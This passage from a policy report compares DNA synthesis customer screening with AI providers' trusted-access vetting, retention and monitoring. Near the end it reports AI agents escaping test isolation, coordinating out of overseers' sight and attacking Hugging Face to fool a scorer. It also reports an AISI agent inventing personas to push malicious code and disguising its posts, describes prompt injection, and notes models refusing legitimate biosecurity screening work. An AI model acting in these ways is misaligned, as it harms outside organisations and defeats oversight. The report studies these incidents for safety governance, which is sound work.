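4. It asks for a written description of the intended use. The protocol calls for an account that makes sense in itself, fits the sequence and matches the customer's expertise.
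5. It resolves any need for an export license.
6. If the buyer is a reseller, the reseller must agree to identify the final recipient and show that it meets the same requirements.
7. The company ships the DNA or refuses the order.

Customers' written descriptions of their intended use are often a weak point. Companies told Carter and colleagues that many customers write only "research purposes". Longer answers can also be hard to judge, because a reviewer who is an expert on one pathogen may know little about another. A biomedical engineer with a PhD who tried judging a mixed set of flagged sequences at a workshop reported "new appreciation for the other side".

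IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that supports screening, offers a form on which the customer's biosafety officer can approve the work, so the synthesis company doesn't have to assess the project itself. The consortium's protocol doesn't explicitly tell companies to ask for a biosafety officer, though the US and UK guidance does. Some highly regarded laboratories have no formal approval process, so IBBIS also accepts other evidence.

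SecureDNA can handle approval before a researcher places an order. An approved researcher submits an electronic token listing the hazards they may order and confirms it with a hardware security key. The token overrides a denial only for the hazards on its list, so permission to order one toxin gene doesn't extend to another.

### Do companies agree about the same customer?

The protocol does not settle several common cases, so companies can follow it and still decide them differently. Carter and colleagues ask whether a working email address is enough to identify someone who orders harmless DNA, whether a company should ever ship to a home, and what a new firm should show to prove it needs a sequence of concern.

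No published study appears to have measured how much DNA synthesis companies' screening differs across a range of customers. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research organization, planned such a test for 2024 and 2025. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes presenting companies with customers who have different attributes and with sequences that pose different levels of risk.

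Acelas and colleagues tested two expert reviewers, though not at DNA companies. The experts checked details such as employer, email domain and sanctions in 41 customer profiles, and were right 89% of the time. They divided the profiles between them, so the study can't show how often two reviewers would disagree about the same customer.

### Thirty-eight suppliers and one false customer

In the best-known test, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology acted as one customer ordering from 38 suppliers. In October 2023, it ordered pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026), which published the full results in January 2026, confirmed that 36 of the suppliers had shipped the DNA. One form of the order went to 25 suppliers, none of them IGSC members,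 and 24 shipped it. Another form went to the other 13, and 12 shipped it.

The buyer's details should have prompted questions. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told a US Senate committee that the buyer used a pseudonym and falsely claimed to work for an organization that does no laboratory experiments. The FBI had approved the test. Of the 36 firms that shipped, one asked for evidence of authorization, because it had noticed pieces of a gene for the toxin ricin in the order. That firm sent the influenza pieces without comment.

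The team later retested eight US firms outside the consortium, after law enforcement had reportedly discussed the first results with them. This time the researchers did not disguise the influenza sequences. All eight firms shipped them, and none verified the buyer's identity or asked for authorization.

These results are alarming, but they don't show that the software missed 36 orders. Every sale was legal, because US law restricted DNA that could produce the virus but not the separate pieces. Several IGSC members told the researchers that they had recognized the sequences and shipped them because the sales were legal. They also said that if they demanded authorization for legal goods, they would lose customers to less careful firms. The experiment couldn't check this explanation, though it fits the firms' incentives. The researchers also didn't make the virus, which would have taken further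 specialist work. The orders came before version 3.0 of the protocol, so they can't show how well companies apply it.

The firms' customer screening is harder to excuse, since nearly all of them sold to a buyer with no relevant publications and no laboratory. Companies usually check a customer thoroughly only after the sequence triggers an alert. If the software misses the sequence, or the company decides that a legal order needs no follow-up, the thorough check never happens.

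### Screening software before and after a fix

Screening software that looks for similarity to known hazards may also miss proteins redesigned with AI tools, which can change a protein's sequence considerably while keeping its predicted shape, and perhaps its function, the same. Microsoft researchers tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). They generated such variants of dangerous proteins on computers and ran them through screening tools, and thousands went undetected.

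The researchers worked quietly with the industry for ten months before they published, and distributed a fix to DNA companies worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. A later review, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, reports that screening flagged 97% of the redesigned sequences after the fix.

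The remaining 3% may be less useful to an attacker than the figure implies, because a variant must both evade screening and still work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory work on harmless proteins that suggests the AI tools tested can't reliably produce variants that do both.

The 2026 study also tested whether four updated tools could recognize fragments of the redesigned sequences. Two did so reliably without further changes. A third missed more as the fragments got shorter, and a fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions from the same suppliers did better. The test was somewhat favorable to the tools because it used sequences that at least three of the four had already detected when whole. Several of the study's authors work for companies that make screening software or DNA.

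Better design tools could eventually produce working proteins that barely resemble any in a database. The researchers expect screeners will then need other evidence, including information about the customer and related orders. They found no software of this kind ready for use.

The problems found in the two sets of tests need different fixes. Microsoft and its partners could improve detection by changing software, but software can't make a company act on an alert when the sale is legal and a competitor will take the order.

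### Market share and the cost of an alert

People often say that IGSC members make 80% of the world's synthetic DNA. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that figure for synthesized genes when five companies founded the consortium in 2009. Membership had grown to 23 by 2022, yet Baum and colleagues still used 80% in 2024. Edison and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies hold 40% of the market. If both figures are right, IGSC members must account for at least half of Chinese production. That is possible, but the 80% looks more like a repeated older estimate than a new measurement.

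Even if the 80% figure is accurate, a malicious buyer can still go to the other 20%. Membership also does not prove that a company still screens well. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) says that companies had to demonstrate their screening to join but did not have to be retested afterwards.

Checking the customer behind a flagged order costs far more than screening the sequence. Acelas and colleagues cite a British estimate of £73 for the check and £0.53 for the screening. Baum and colleagues estimate that a system like theirs would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. At £73 each, 100 checks a day would cost about £2.7 million a year, which is a small sum for a global industry.

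Less precise software would make screening more expensive. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, an account of revisions to US guidance, says that many companies and others who commented named the manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening. The £2.7 million figure also excludes the business a company loses when customers leave while it asks questions.

AI can make part of the work cheaper. In the study by Acelas and colleagues, human experts took about 16 minutes per customer, at a cost of $14.04. When the best AI system gathered the evidence and a person made the decision, the time fell to 2.5 minutes and the cost to $1.18, with similar accuracy. These figures don't include later correspondence with the customer.

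The customers in that comparison were real researchers, but the AI set-ups had more trouble with deception. In a small separate test, eight of ten accepted an invented laboratory whose name and web address resembled those of a real Belgian company. The study also had to exclude several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the screening task on biosecurity grounds, even though screening is meant to prevent biological misuse.

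### Policy in the US and UK

In July 2026, Acelas and colleagues reported that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA companies to screen customers, and the UK still relied on guidance from 2024. According to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the US government was reviewing its 2024 framework, while a bipartisan bill in Congress and another in California would make screening mandatory. Carter and colleagues expect revised rules in the UK and US to lead to certification or licensing.

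### A package and a stream

A DNA synthesis company can inspect a complete order and hold it until satisfied. But use of an AI model continues for months, and its purpose may become clear only gradually. A customer might ask for summaries of papers about a virus in March, help with an experiment in May and advice on handling samples in July. Each request could come from an honest scientist, so a reviewer might have to read them together to notice a problem.

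| | DNA order | Use of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the company inspects | One complete sequence | A continuing series of requests and answers |
| Basis for an alert | Similarity to known hazards | Mostly a judgment about meaning and context |
| Time for human review | Before shipping | Usually after the model has answered |
| Evidence after delivery | Usually none | Later requests, if the provider keeps records |
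| Power to correct a mistake | Refuse the next order | End access during the project |

Common standards would help both DNA synthesis companies and AI providers. Carter and colleagues propose starting with a short list of warning signs that every company agrees to investigate, such as an attempt to stay anonymous or a match with the UN sanctions list. They also propose accepting different evidence in different countries. AI providers could agree on a similar minimum for their most sensitive tiers, so that applicants can't avoid these checks by switching providers.

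But a voluntary standard may not survive competition. Edison and colleagues report that when France publicized legal controls on some DNA sequences in 2024, more of the companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools, after previously turning down free ones. This is the researchers' own account and not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that liability can lead companies to screen when the price of software isn't the obstacle.

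Outside testing, especially retesting, could also be applied to AI providers. The first round of orders revealed the problem, and the second showed that a warning hadn't fixed it at any of the eight firms. An AI provider's auditor could likewise test again after the provider says it has fixed a weakness. The auditor should test vetting and safeguards together, because a company can do well on each separately and still fail to connect a doubtful customer with a worrying request.

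DNA synthesis companies and AI providers both need to check customers and content, but the order can differ. DNA companies investigate most customers closely only after an alert. Trusted-access programs for biology vet the institution before its scientists send any requests, so the vetting happens even if a later alert is missed. However, AI providers risk relying too much on this initial vetting.

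AI providers would find it difficult to copy the DNA industry's narrow exemptions. Software can check whether a DNA sequence is listed on a researcher's exemption token, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a request to a model belongs to an approved vaccine project. Holding every doubtful request for human review would also make a model nearly useless for long tasks. Providers can compensate by monitoring later requests and ending access if a project changes direction.

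## Setting conditions, watching use and withdrawing access

Vetting only shows what a customer is like when it applies. Later, its staff may change, someone may steal its credentials, or it may want to use the model for work it never mentioned. Providers therefore attach conditions to their approval, watch how customers use the access, and reserve the right to end it.

### What an approved organization signs

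An organization that joins Trusted Access for Cyber, the program behind Daybreak, signs an addendum to its ordinary contract with OpenAI, in which it warrants that its application is true and agrees to report any material change. For example, a firm that applied to defend its own network would have to tell OpenAI if it wanted to use the model for something else. Giving false information or failing to report a change is a material breach, which in most contracts lets the other party end the agreement.

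Only the organization's own staff may use the access, and only through credentials OpenAI has approved: the account ID, its API keys and the IDs of particular users. The organization is responsible for everything anyone does with these credentials. It must report a suspected leak immediately, whereas OpenAI's biology program allows 24 hours.

As in the biology program, the customer must also cover what OpenAI owes third parties after a breach of the terms, and the addendum removes the usual limits on the customer's liability. As worded, this clause could extend to a thief's use of a stolen key. Suppose an intruder uses a small testing firm's key to damage a hospital's computers, and the hospital wins $5 million from OpenAI. OpenAI could try to claim the whole sum from the firm, which may have less than a tenth of that. The clause gives the firm a strong reason to guard its keys, but OpenAI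 could recover only what the firm is able to pay.

Both companies reserve their stricter tiers for organizations. Terms like these suit organizations better than individuals, who could rarely pay and have no employer supervising them.

Government customers get narrower terms. Contractors may use the government version only for the approved government work, so a company that defends an agency's network can't use that access to protect its own offices.

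### Protecting the approved account

Both companies also set rules to keep thieves out of approved accounts.

| Access | Main account-security conditions |
|---|---|
| Daybreak, individuals | A physical security key and a second secure way to sign in |
| GPT-6 Cyber through the API | Requests only from approved network addresses |
| Defense Access, until December 15, 2026 | Multi-factor authentication; API keys that last at most seven days |
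| Defense Access, from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication; no long-lived API keys |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks; up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection; up to 25 users |

OpenAI set September 1, 2026 as the deadline for individual members' hardware keys, but a later help page gives existing members until October 1. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, because the secret has to stay on a physical device that can't copy it. The key must also provide proof of its model when the member registers it.

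These rules can lock out honest members too. A member who loses every way of signing in needs a saved recovery key and then has to wait 48 hours. Without the key, they may lose the account permanently. Support staff can't bypass the process, even for the owner, so an impostor can't talk them into handing over the account.

API keys are a different problem, because software uses them without a person signing in. Anthropic's seven-day limit reduces the damage from a leak. If a key leaks at a random moment in its life, it stays valid for another 3.5 days on average, compared with 45 days for a key that lasts 90. The limit also makes stolen keys harder to sell. If a thief takes two days to find a buyer, about two in seven keys will have expired.

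But 3.5 days is a long time for a model that can work on its own for hours or days. A thief who stays inside the customer's systems can also steal each new key. This is probably why Anthropic is ending long-lived keys for Defense Access. It recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential. If that credential lasted an hour, it would keep working for an average of 30 minutes after a leak.

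Anthropic's current page is inconsistent about keys for the two higher tiers. Applicants attest that they replace keys every seven days, but the setup instructions for Anthropic's own API tell them to turn keys off. Applicants should plan for the stricter rule.

OpenAI's allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a stolen key won't work from any other address, even if it hasn't expired. The allowlist won't stop a dishonest employee, or an intruder who sends requests through the company's own network.

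Limiting the number of users helps because each additional person raises the risk that someone will lose control of their access. Suppose each user has a 1% chance per year of losing control, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss in a year is 22% with 25 users, 53% with 75, and nearly 100% with 1,000. An approved organization can replace users without applying again, but in the two higher tiers it can add only members of the team named in its application.

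### Records and confidentiality

A provider often has to compare requests to notice misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation may look unremarkable on its own. Similarly, a spying or extortion campaign may become visible only across many sessions. A system that checks each request and then discards it can't make these comparisons.

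On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default on its most capable models. It began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had not stored before. Nobody at Anthropic can read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers may look if automated systems flag something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do.

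Anthropic said in a risk report that its data retention rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but that retention was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Banks, law firms and drug companies generally accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Many have legal limits on who may see their information, and letting another company hold their data meant they had to notify customers and rewrite contracts.

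Anthropic has not explained why 30 days is the right retention period, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out. Related requests made two months apart would never be on file together unless the first had been flagged on its own. A longer period would catch slower attackers but would also leave more confidential data for a thief to steal.

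Both companies have since offered compromises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* followed two weeks later. Under both approaches, automated systems compare related requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys the customer holds.

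Anthropic's system works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into its own cloud storage for 30 days.
2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs on some platforms, periodically scans them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials.
3. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a record that gives the type of harm and identifies the conversations but leaves out their text.
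4. The customer's security team reads the conversations and decides what to do.
5. The team reports back to Anthropic, which has received an alert but can't read the conversations.

Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that eligible customers could join a public beta from November 23, 2026. Until then, Anthropic let them use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. By Anthropic's own argument, it was less able during those months to detect attacks spread over many requests from these customers' accounts.

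| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can read flagged content | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | Nowhere after processing | Nobody at the provider | Results of automated checks on single requests |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The flagged content |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage | The customer | That there is an alert, with details such as the type of harm |
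| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer | Type and severity of the suspected misuse |

OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention. It keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, because the law requires it to report apparent cases. Private Safety Processing also doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

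The compromises work best when a thief has stolen an honest customer's key, because the customer can recognize work that its staff didn't do and has good reason to cut the thief off. They work worst against a malicious customer, which would receive the alerts about its own activity. A dishonest company could describe a real attack as an authorized test, and Anthropic couldn't read the conversation to check. Anthropic could still act on a series of similar alerts, or ask an independent auditor to examine some of them.

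Separate storage also makes it harder to trace an attack across customers. Anthropic says good detection means comparing accounts as well as sessions. If an attacker uses stolen keys from five companies and each company stores its own records, Anthropic can compare the alerts but probably not the conversations that produced them.

The customer also has to staff the alert queue. If an alert arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, an attacker gains 63 hours. Large banks have people on duty all weekend, but a small testing firm may not, and most of the more than 100 organizations that advised Anthropic on the design were large.

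The trusted-access programs handle data retention differently. Anthropic's exemptions cover only internal work, so members must turn retention on for any product they offer to clients. OpenAI treats Daybreak approval and zero data retention separately, except that projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts from itself while its models process them. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs.

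### Customers of the customer

An approved company could let customers who haven't been vetted use the model, so both developers forbid unapproved outside use. OpenAI doesn't allow members to resell Daybreak access, build it into a product or pass other people's requests through it. Security companies that want to use the model on clients' behalf have to join a separate partner program, which doesn't give the clients access.

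Anthropic sorts outside uses by how much control the client gets:

- In a managed service, the security firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- In a constrained product, clients use a tool built for defensive work, such as a scanner that returns a list of flaws, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output.
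- An unconstrained product is anything else, including one in which clients can prompt the model.

Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, and for constrained products only with Defense Access. Each service or product needs its own approval, a security contact and sign-off from a company officer. Anthropic can remove a company from the program for serving clients without approval.

Anthropic's distinction between internal and external use depends on whom the work is for. A researcher who looks for flaws in another company's software under a bug bounty counts as an internal user if they work independently and follow the program's rules, but would need approval for external use to do the same test for a paying client. The researcher still has to establish separately that the system's owner permits the test.

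Limiting what clients can do with a product protects against a client who asks for an attack tool, but not against one who submits somebody else's code or network. The security firm has to catch the second kind of client. Anthropic asks the firm to explain who uses the product and how, but the firm's own checks matter more because Anthropic may never learn the clients' names.

Companies that already serve the public through an API have to keep their approved work separate from customer traffic. Both providers let them turn on access for selected projects or workspaces. Anthropic's Team plans can't be divided this way, so a company on one shouldn't use it to serve clients until Anthropic has approved the service.

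### What monitoring has caught

The best-known cases are those that providers chose to disclose. In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for a major spying operation that was later stopped, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats*. In February 2026, Anthropic linked fraudulent accounts to the copying of its models. In September, it described an operation that used several AI agents and stolen credentials against roughly 50 organizations, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI has also seen more attempts to misuse and copy its models.

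These cases show that providers can uncover organized campaigns, but they are weak evidence of how much monitoring misses, because providers can't disclose operations they haven't noticed. The number of targets also doesn't show whether detection came early enough to protect them. If attackers had already reached most of the 50 organizations when Anthropic detected the campaign, the discovery helped investigators more than the victims.

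A better measure would be the time from the first misuse to detection, and from detection to the end of access. News coverage of the spying campaign and the September operation gives neither. The Mythos leak is a rough comparison. Bloomberg reported that outsiders still had access to the model two weeks after they first got in. If a program's keys expire after seven days, a thief would need at least one replacement key to keep access for two weeks, so an intrusion that long suggests a weakness that changing keys doesn't fix.

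Detecting attempts to copy a model requires different monitoring from detecting spying. A competitor needs a large number of answers, and can spread its requests over many accounts so that none stands out. Identity checks make each account more expensive, but if forged documents cost $150 per approved account, 1,000 accounts would cost $150,000, which a company hoping to copy a leading model might well pay. The provider then has to use payments, timing or similarities between requests to recognize that the accounts belong together.

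Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy. Ansari notes that checking every query affects privacy more directly than checking a training run does, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

### Taking access away

A customer can lose access because of what it did or because its account no longer meets the conditions. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund, ask for more documents, or add restrictions. The addendum sets no notice period, so a security team could lose the model while investigating a break-in.

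Breaches of the security conditions are easier to establish. An individual can lose access to Daybreak by turning off the required account protection or by no longer having a qualifying hardware key. In Anthropic's program, a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements. These measures don't affect the rest of the account, so a person who loses Daybreak keeps ChatGPT and existing chats.

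Switching off access is quick. When an administrator changes an API project's Daybreak setting, the change takes up to about 15 minutes to take effect, or about 10 minutes for users of OpenAI's coding app. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for its own suspensions. Finding misuse and deciding what it means will usually take much longer than switching off access.

Getting access back is slower. Someone who lost access to Daybreak because of an account security problem has to fix it, verify their identity again and go through another review, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the result, as with the company's other identity checks. Anthropic's program page doesn't describe a separate appeal for members whose access the company withdraws.

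Private monitoring complicates appeals because OpenAI can't read the conversation that led to a sanction unless the customer shares it. A law firm that had analyzed malware from a client's network might have a good explanation but be unable to disclose the evidence. It would then have to accept the sanction or appeal without it.

OpenAI has also withdrawn access because of its own mistake. It corrected what it called a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and apologized for the disruption. Its notice doesn't give the number of people affected or describe the fault. The process may have approved people without completing a required check, but this is a guess based on the fact that correcting the fault led to removals.

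Members whom OpenAI asked to verify again had to reapply under the current requirements, which could be stricter than those they had originally met. OpenAI promised them a review but did not promise to restore their access. Immediate removal makes sense when someone may have stolen an account or when a provider has no idea who is behind it. For members with a clean record and a hardware key, OpenAI could have set a short deadline for the new check, kept their access on and monitored them more closely in the meantime. An impostor could have used the extra days, but this approach would have spared honest defenders an interruption they had done nothing to cause.

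## Whether knowing the customer constrains the customer's agents

A security firm might have its administrator verified on Monday and be running 20 agents under its account by Thursday. The administrator can read the contract and worry about losing access, but the agents take the actions, and the contract affects them only through whatever the firm does to control them.

### Where the record of identity ends

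If one of those agents tries a password on a stranger's server, an investigator can trace that action back to the administrator only if there is a record at every step in between.

| Step | Who normally holds the record | What the record can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The provider and its identity company | Whether that person still controls the account |
| Organization | The provider | Which employees use the access |
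| Project or workspace | The provider | What each request is for |
| API key or temporary credential | The provider | Which person or program used it |
| Agent | The customer, if its software keeps logs | Why the agent chose the action |
| Sub-agent | The software that started it, if it keeps logs | Which agent or person wanted the work done |
| Action | The customer's logs and the system the agent reached | Whose agent it was |

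The provider can usually trace a request no further than the key. The credentials that OpenAI approves for security customers identify accounts, keys and users, but not agents. If 20 agents share one key, the provider receives their requests as a single mixed stream. It may be able to separate them by content, but the customer's software assigns the jobs and doesn't have to report to the provider which agent got each one.

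Ansari distinguishes four roles: developing a model, deploying it in a service, using it, and retraining it or building software around it. Different companies may fill these roles, so a check on the company that deploys an agent reveals little about an outside developer who wrote the agent's software.

The trail can also break at the stranger's server, which records the login that the agent used. That login may belong to somebody with no connection to the firm.

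### What identity lets a provider do

Knowing the customer could constrain its agents, the argument goes, because the customer controls them and has something to lose. A firm that has given its real name and accepted liability for misuse has good reason to limit what its agents can access and to keep someone on duty to supervise them. The penalty can work by deterring the firm, even if it doesn't deter the agent.

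Knowing who a customer is also lets a provider cut off all of that customer's access at once. Suppose the firm has 40 keys, and an agent using one of them attacks a hospital. A provider that knows only the key can disable it, but the firm's software may switch to another. If the provider knows that all 40 belong to the firm, it can suspend them together and refuse a new application. The firm could still move its agents to another provider or to an open-weight model.

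Liability also depends on identity, because no court can make an agent pay damages. A record linking the agent to a firm gives the hospital somebody to sue, but it doesn't settle who should pay. The model's developer, the company that built the agent and the firm that ran it can each blame the others. Ansari cites a legal analysis that found the EU's AI Act leaves responsibility for harm from deployed systems largely unresolved.

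The most promising use of identity is to give customers' agents more autonomy only when the customers show that their security is good, because this can prevent harm. A provider could start a new customer with five agents that need approval to act outside a test network. It could allow 50 unattended agents once an auditor has tried and failed to break out of the customer's sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents run. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep security work away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to test their sandboxes regularly. In August 2026 it listed these steps as best practices, not conditions of entry.

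### Why that leverage may fail

Customers can't control activity they don't know about. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a bulletin from a US defense security agency in which 44% of the organizations surveyed had little or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing. The article's author works for Illumio, which sells security software, and he doesn't describe the sample. Even if the true share were half that, more than a fifth of organizations would struggle to answer a provider's questions about an incident.

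An attacker can also hijack an honest customer's agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a piece of code, and the agent may follow them. The agent's requests still come from the right account, with a valid key and from an approved network address, so hardware keys and address lists don't block them. Suspending the customer would stop the agent but penalize a victim of the attack.

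Even when the customer is at fault, the sanction may come too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer runs 200 agents, each taking an action every five seconds, and that the provider needs 40 minutes to notice a problem and revoke access. The agents take 96,000 actions in that time, or 480 each. The table assumes that one action in 1,000 is harmful.

| Invented case | Actions attempted before access ends | Harmful actions completed |
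|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 96,000 | 96 |
| The provider needs 15 minutes, not 40 | 36,000 | 36 |
| The customer may run only 20 agents | 9,600 | About 10 |
| Automatic review stops 90% of harmful actions | 96,000 | About 10 |
| All three changes | 3,600 | Fewer than 1 |

Knowing the customer's name doesn't directly change any of these numbers, so it helps only if the provider uses what it knows to respond faster or to require a lower limit or a review.

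Human approval would not work at this pace. Even if only 1% of the 96,000 actions needed approval, someone would have to decide 24 cases a minute.

Revoking access also leaves some of the damage in place. An agent can't plan its next step without the model, but passwords it has copied, accounts it has opened and programs it has started elsewhere may keep working.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in July 2026 offer a test of part of this argument, because it was already known who was running the agents. In the larger one, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI was the developer, provider and operator, so it knew everything about the operator that an identity check could establish.

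OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but many of them found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

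OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. The dates show that the agents acted for some time before OpenAI understood what they were doing.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package server | Investigated an alert, but decided the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server | Found the takeover and rebuilt the server |
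| July 8 | Reached the internet through another flaw | Had restarted its security tests the day before |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice the attack |
| July 17 | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated a new alert, linked its agents to Hugging Face and began shutting the tests down |

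On July 17, OpenAI, which operated the attacking agents, contacted Hugging Face because it thought it might be a victim too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This plainly illustrates the objection that customers may not know what their agents are doing. OpenAI had far more expertise and better records than most customers have.

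Hugging Face knew even less when it announced the break-in on July 16. It could tell that agents had carried out the attack but not which model they used, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had used ordinary Hugging Face users' logins, which somebody had exposed online, and had also worked through a third company's customer account. Tracing the logins would have led Hugging Face to people who had at most failed to protect a password.

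The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

Until early July, many of OpenAI's test workloads used the same credential for the package server, so the login alone could not show which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6. Two days later, agents got out by a different route. Separate logins for each agent would have made the activity easier to trace, but would not have fixed the flaw that let them out.

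The agents also created a chain of command that no person had set up. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. A system that records only the delegations people approve would have missed all of these assignments.

The threat of a penalty did not deter the agents. According to METR, they recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, because they expected it to help them cheat on the test and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that might be useful to the group.

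Speed mattered less in the Hugging Face attack than in the invented example. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face timeline that covers about 17,600 actions recovered from four and a half days. That is fewer than three a minute on average, compared with 2,400 in the example. At that pace, the agents would have taken about 110 actions in 40 minutes. The recovered log doesn't include everything the agents did, and they were probably much faster at times. But about eight days passed between their first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert that led OpenAI to the cause, so faster detection would have achieved more than faster revocation.

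Once OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, it could act on all of them. By July 23 it had shut down the known workloads using the family of research models behind most of the attack. It then found another version in use and shut that down on July 29. Hugging Face could only protect its own systems. An outside provider that could link all of a customer's accounts would have similar power over the models it supplies.

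METR also used the operator's records to correct a mistake about motive. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This analysis took three researchers six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 in free use of its models, which helped them read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Few providers would spend as much on an ordinary customer's incident.

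### Nineteen actions in AISI's tests

AISI found a smaller case two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a simulated break-in with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' security classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so these figures are a poor guide to how often either model misbehaves.

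In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

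A provider that had verified AISI perfectly would have learned nothing about the people AISI's agent invented. Another agent left accounts and instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Several agents could therefore use a single online account in turn, and GitHub had no way to recognize any of them.

AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28 and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, so most of the delay, as in OpenAI's case, came before anyone noticed the problem. AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

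On the day AISI reported its findings, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that a second testing organization had found more cases and that some attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded.

### What the incidents leave open about customers

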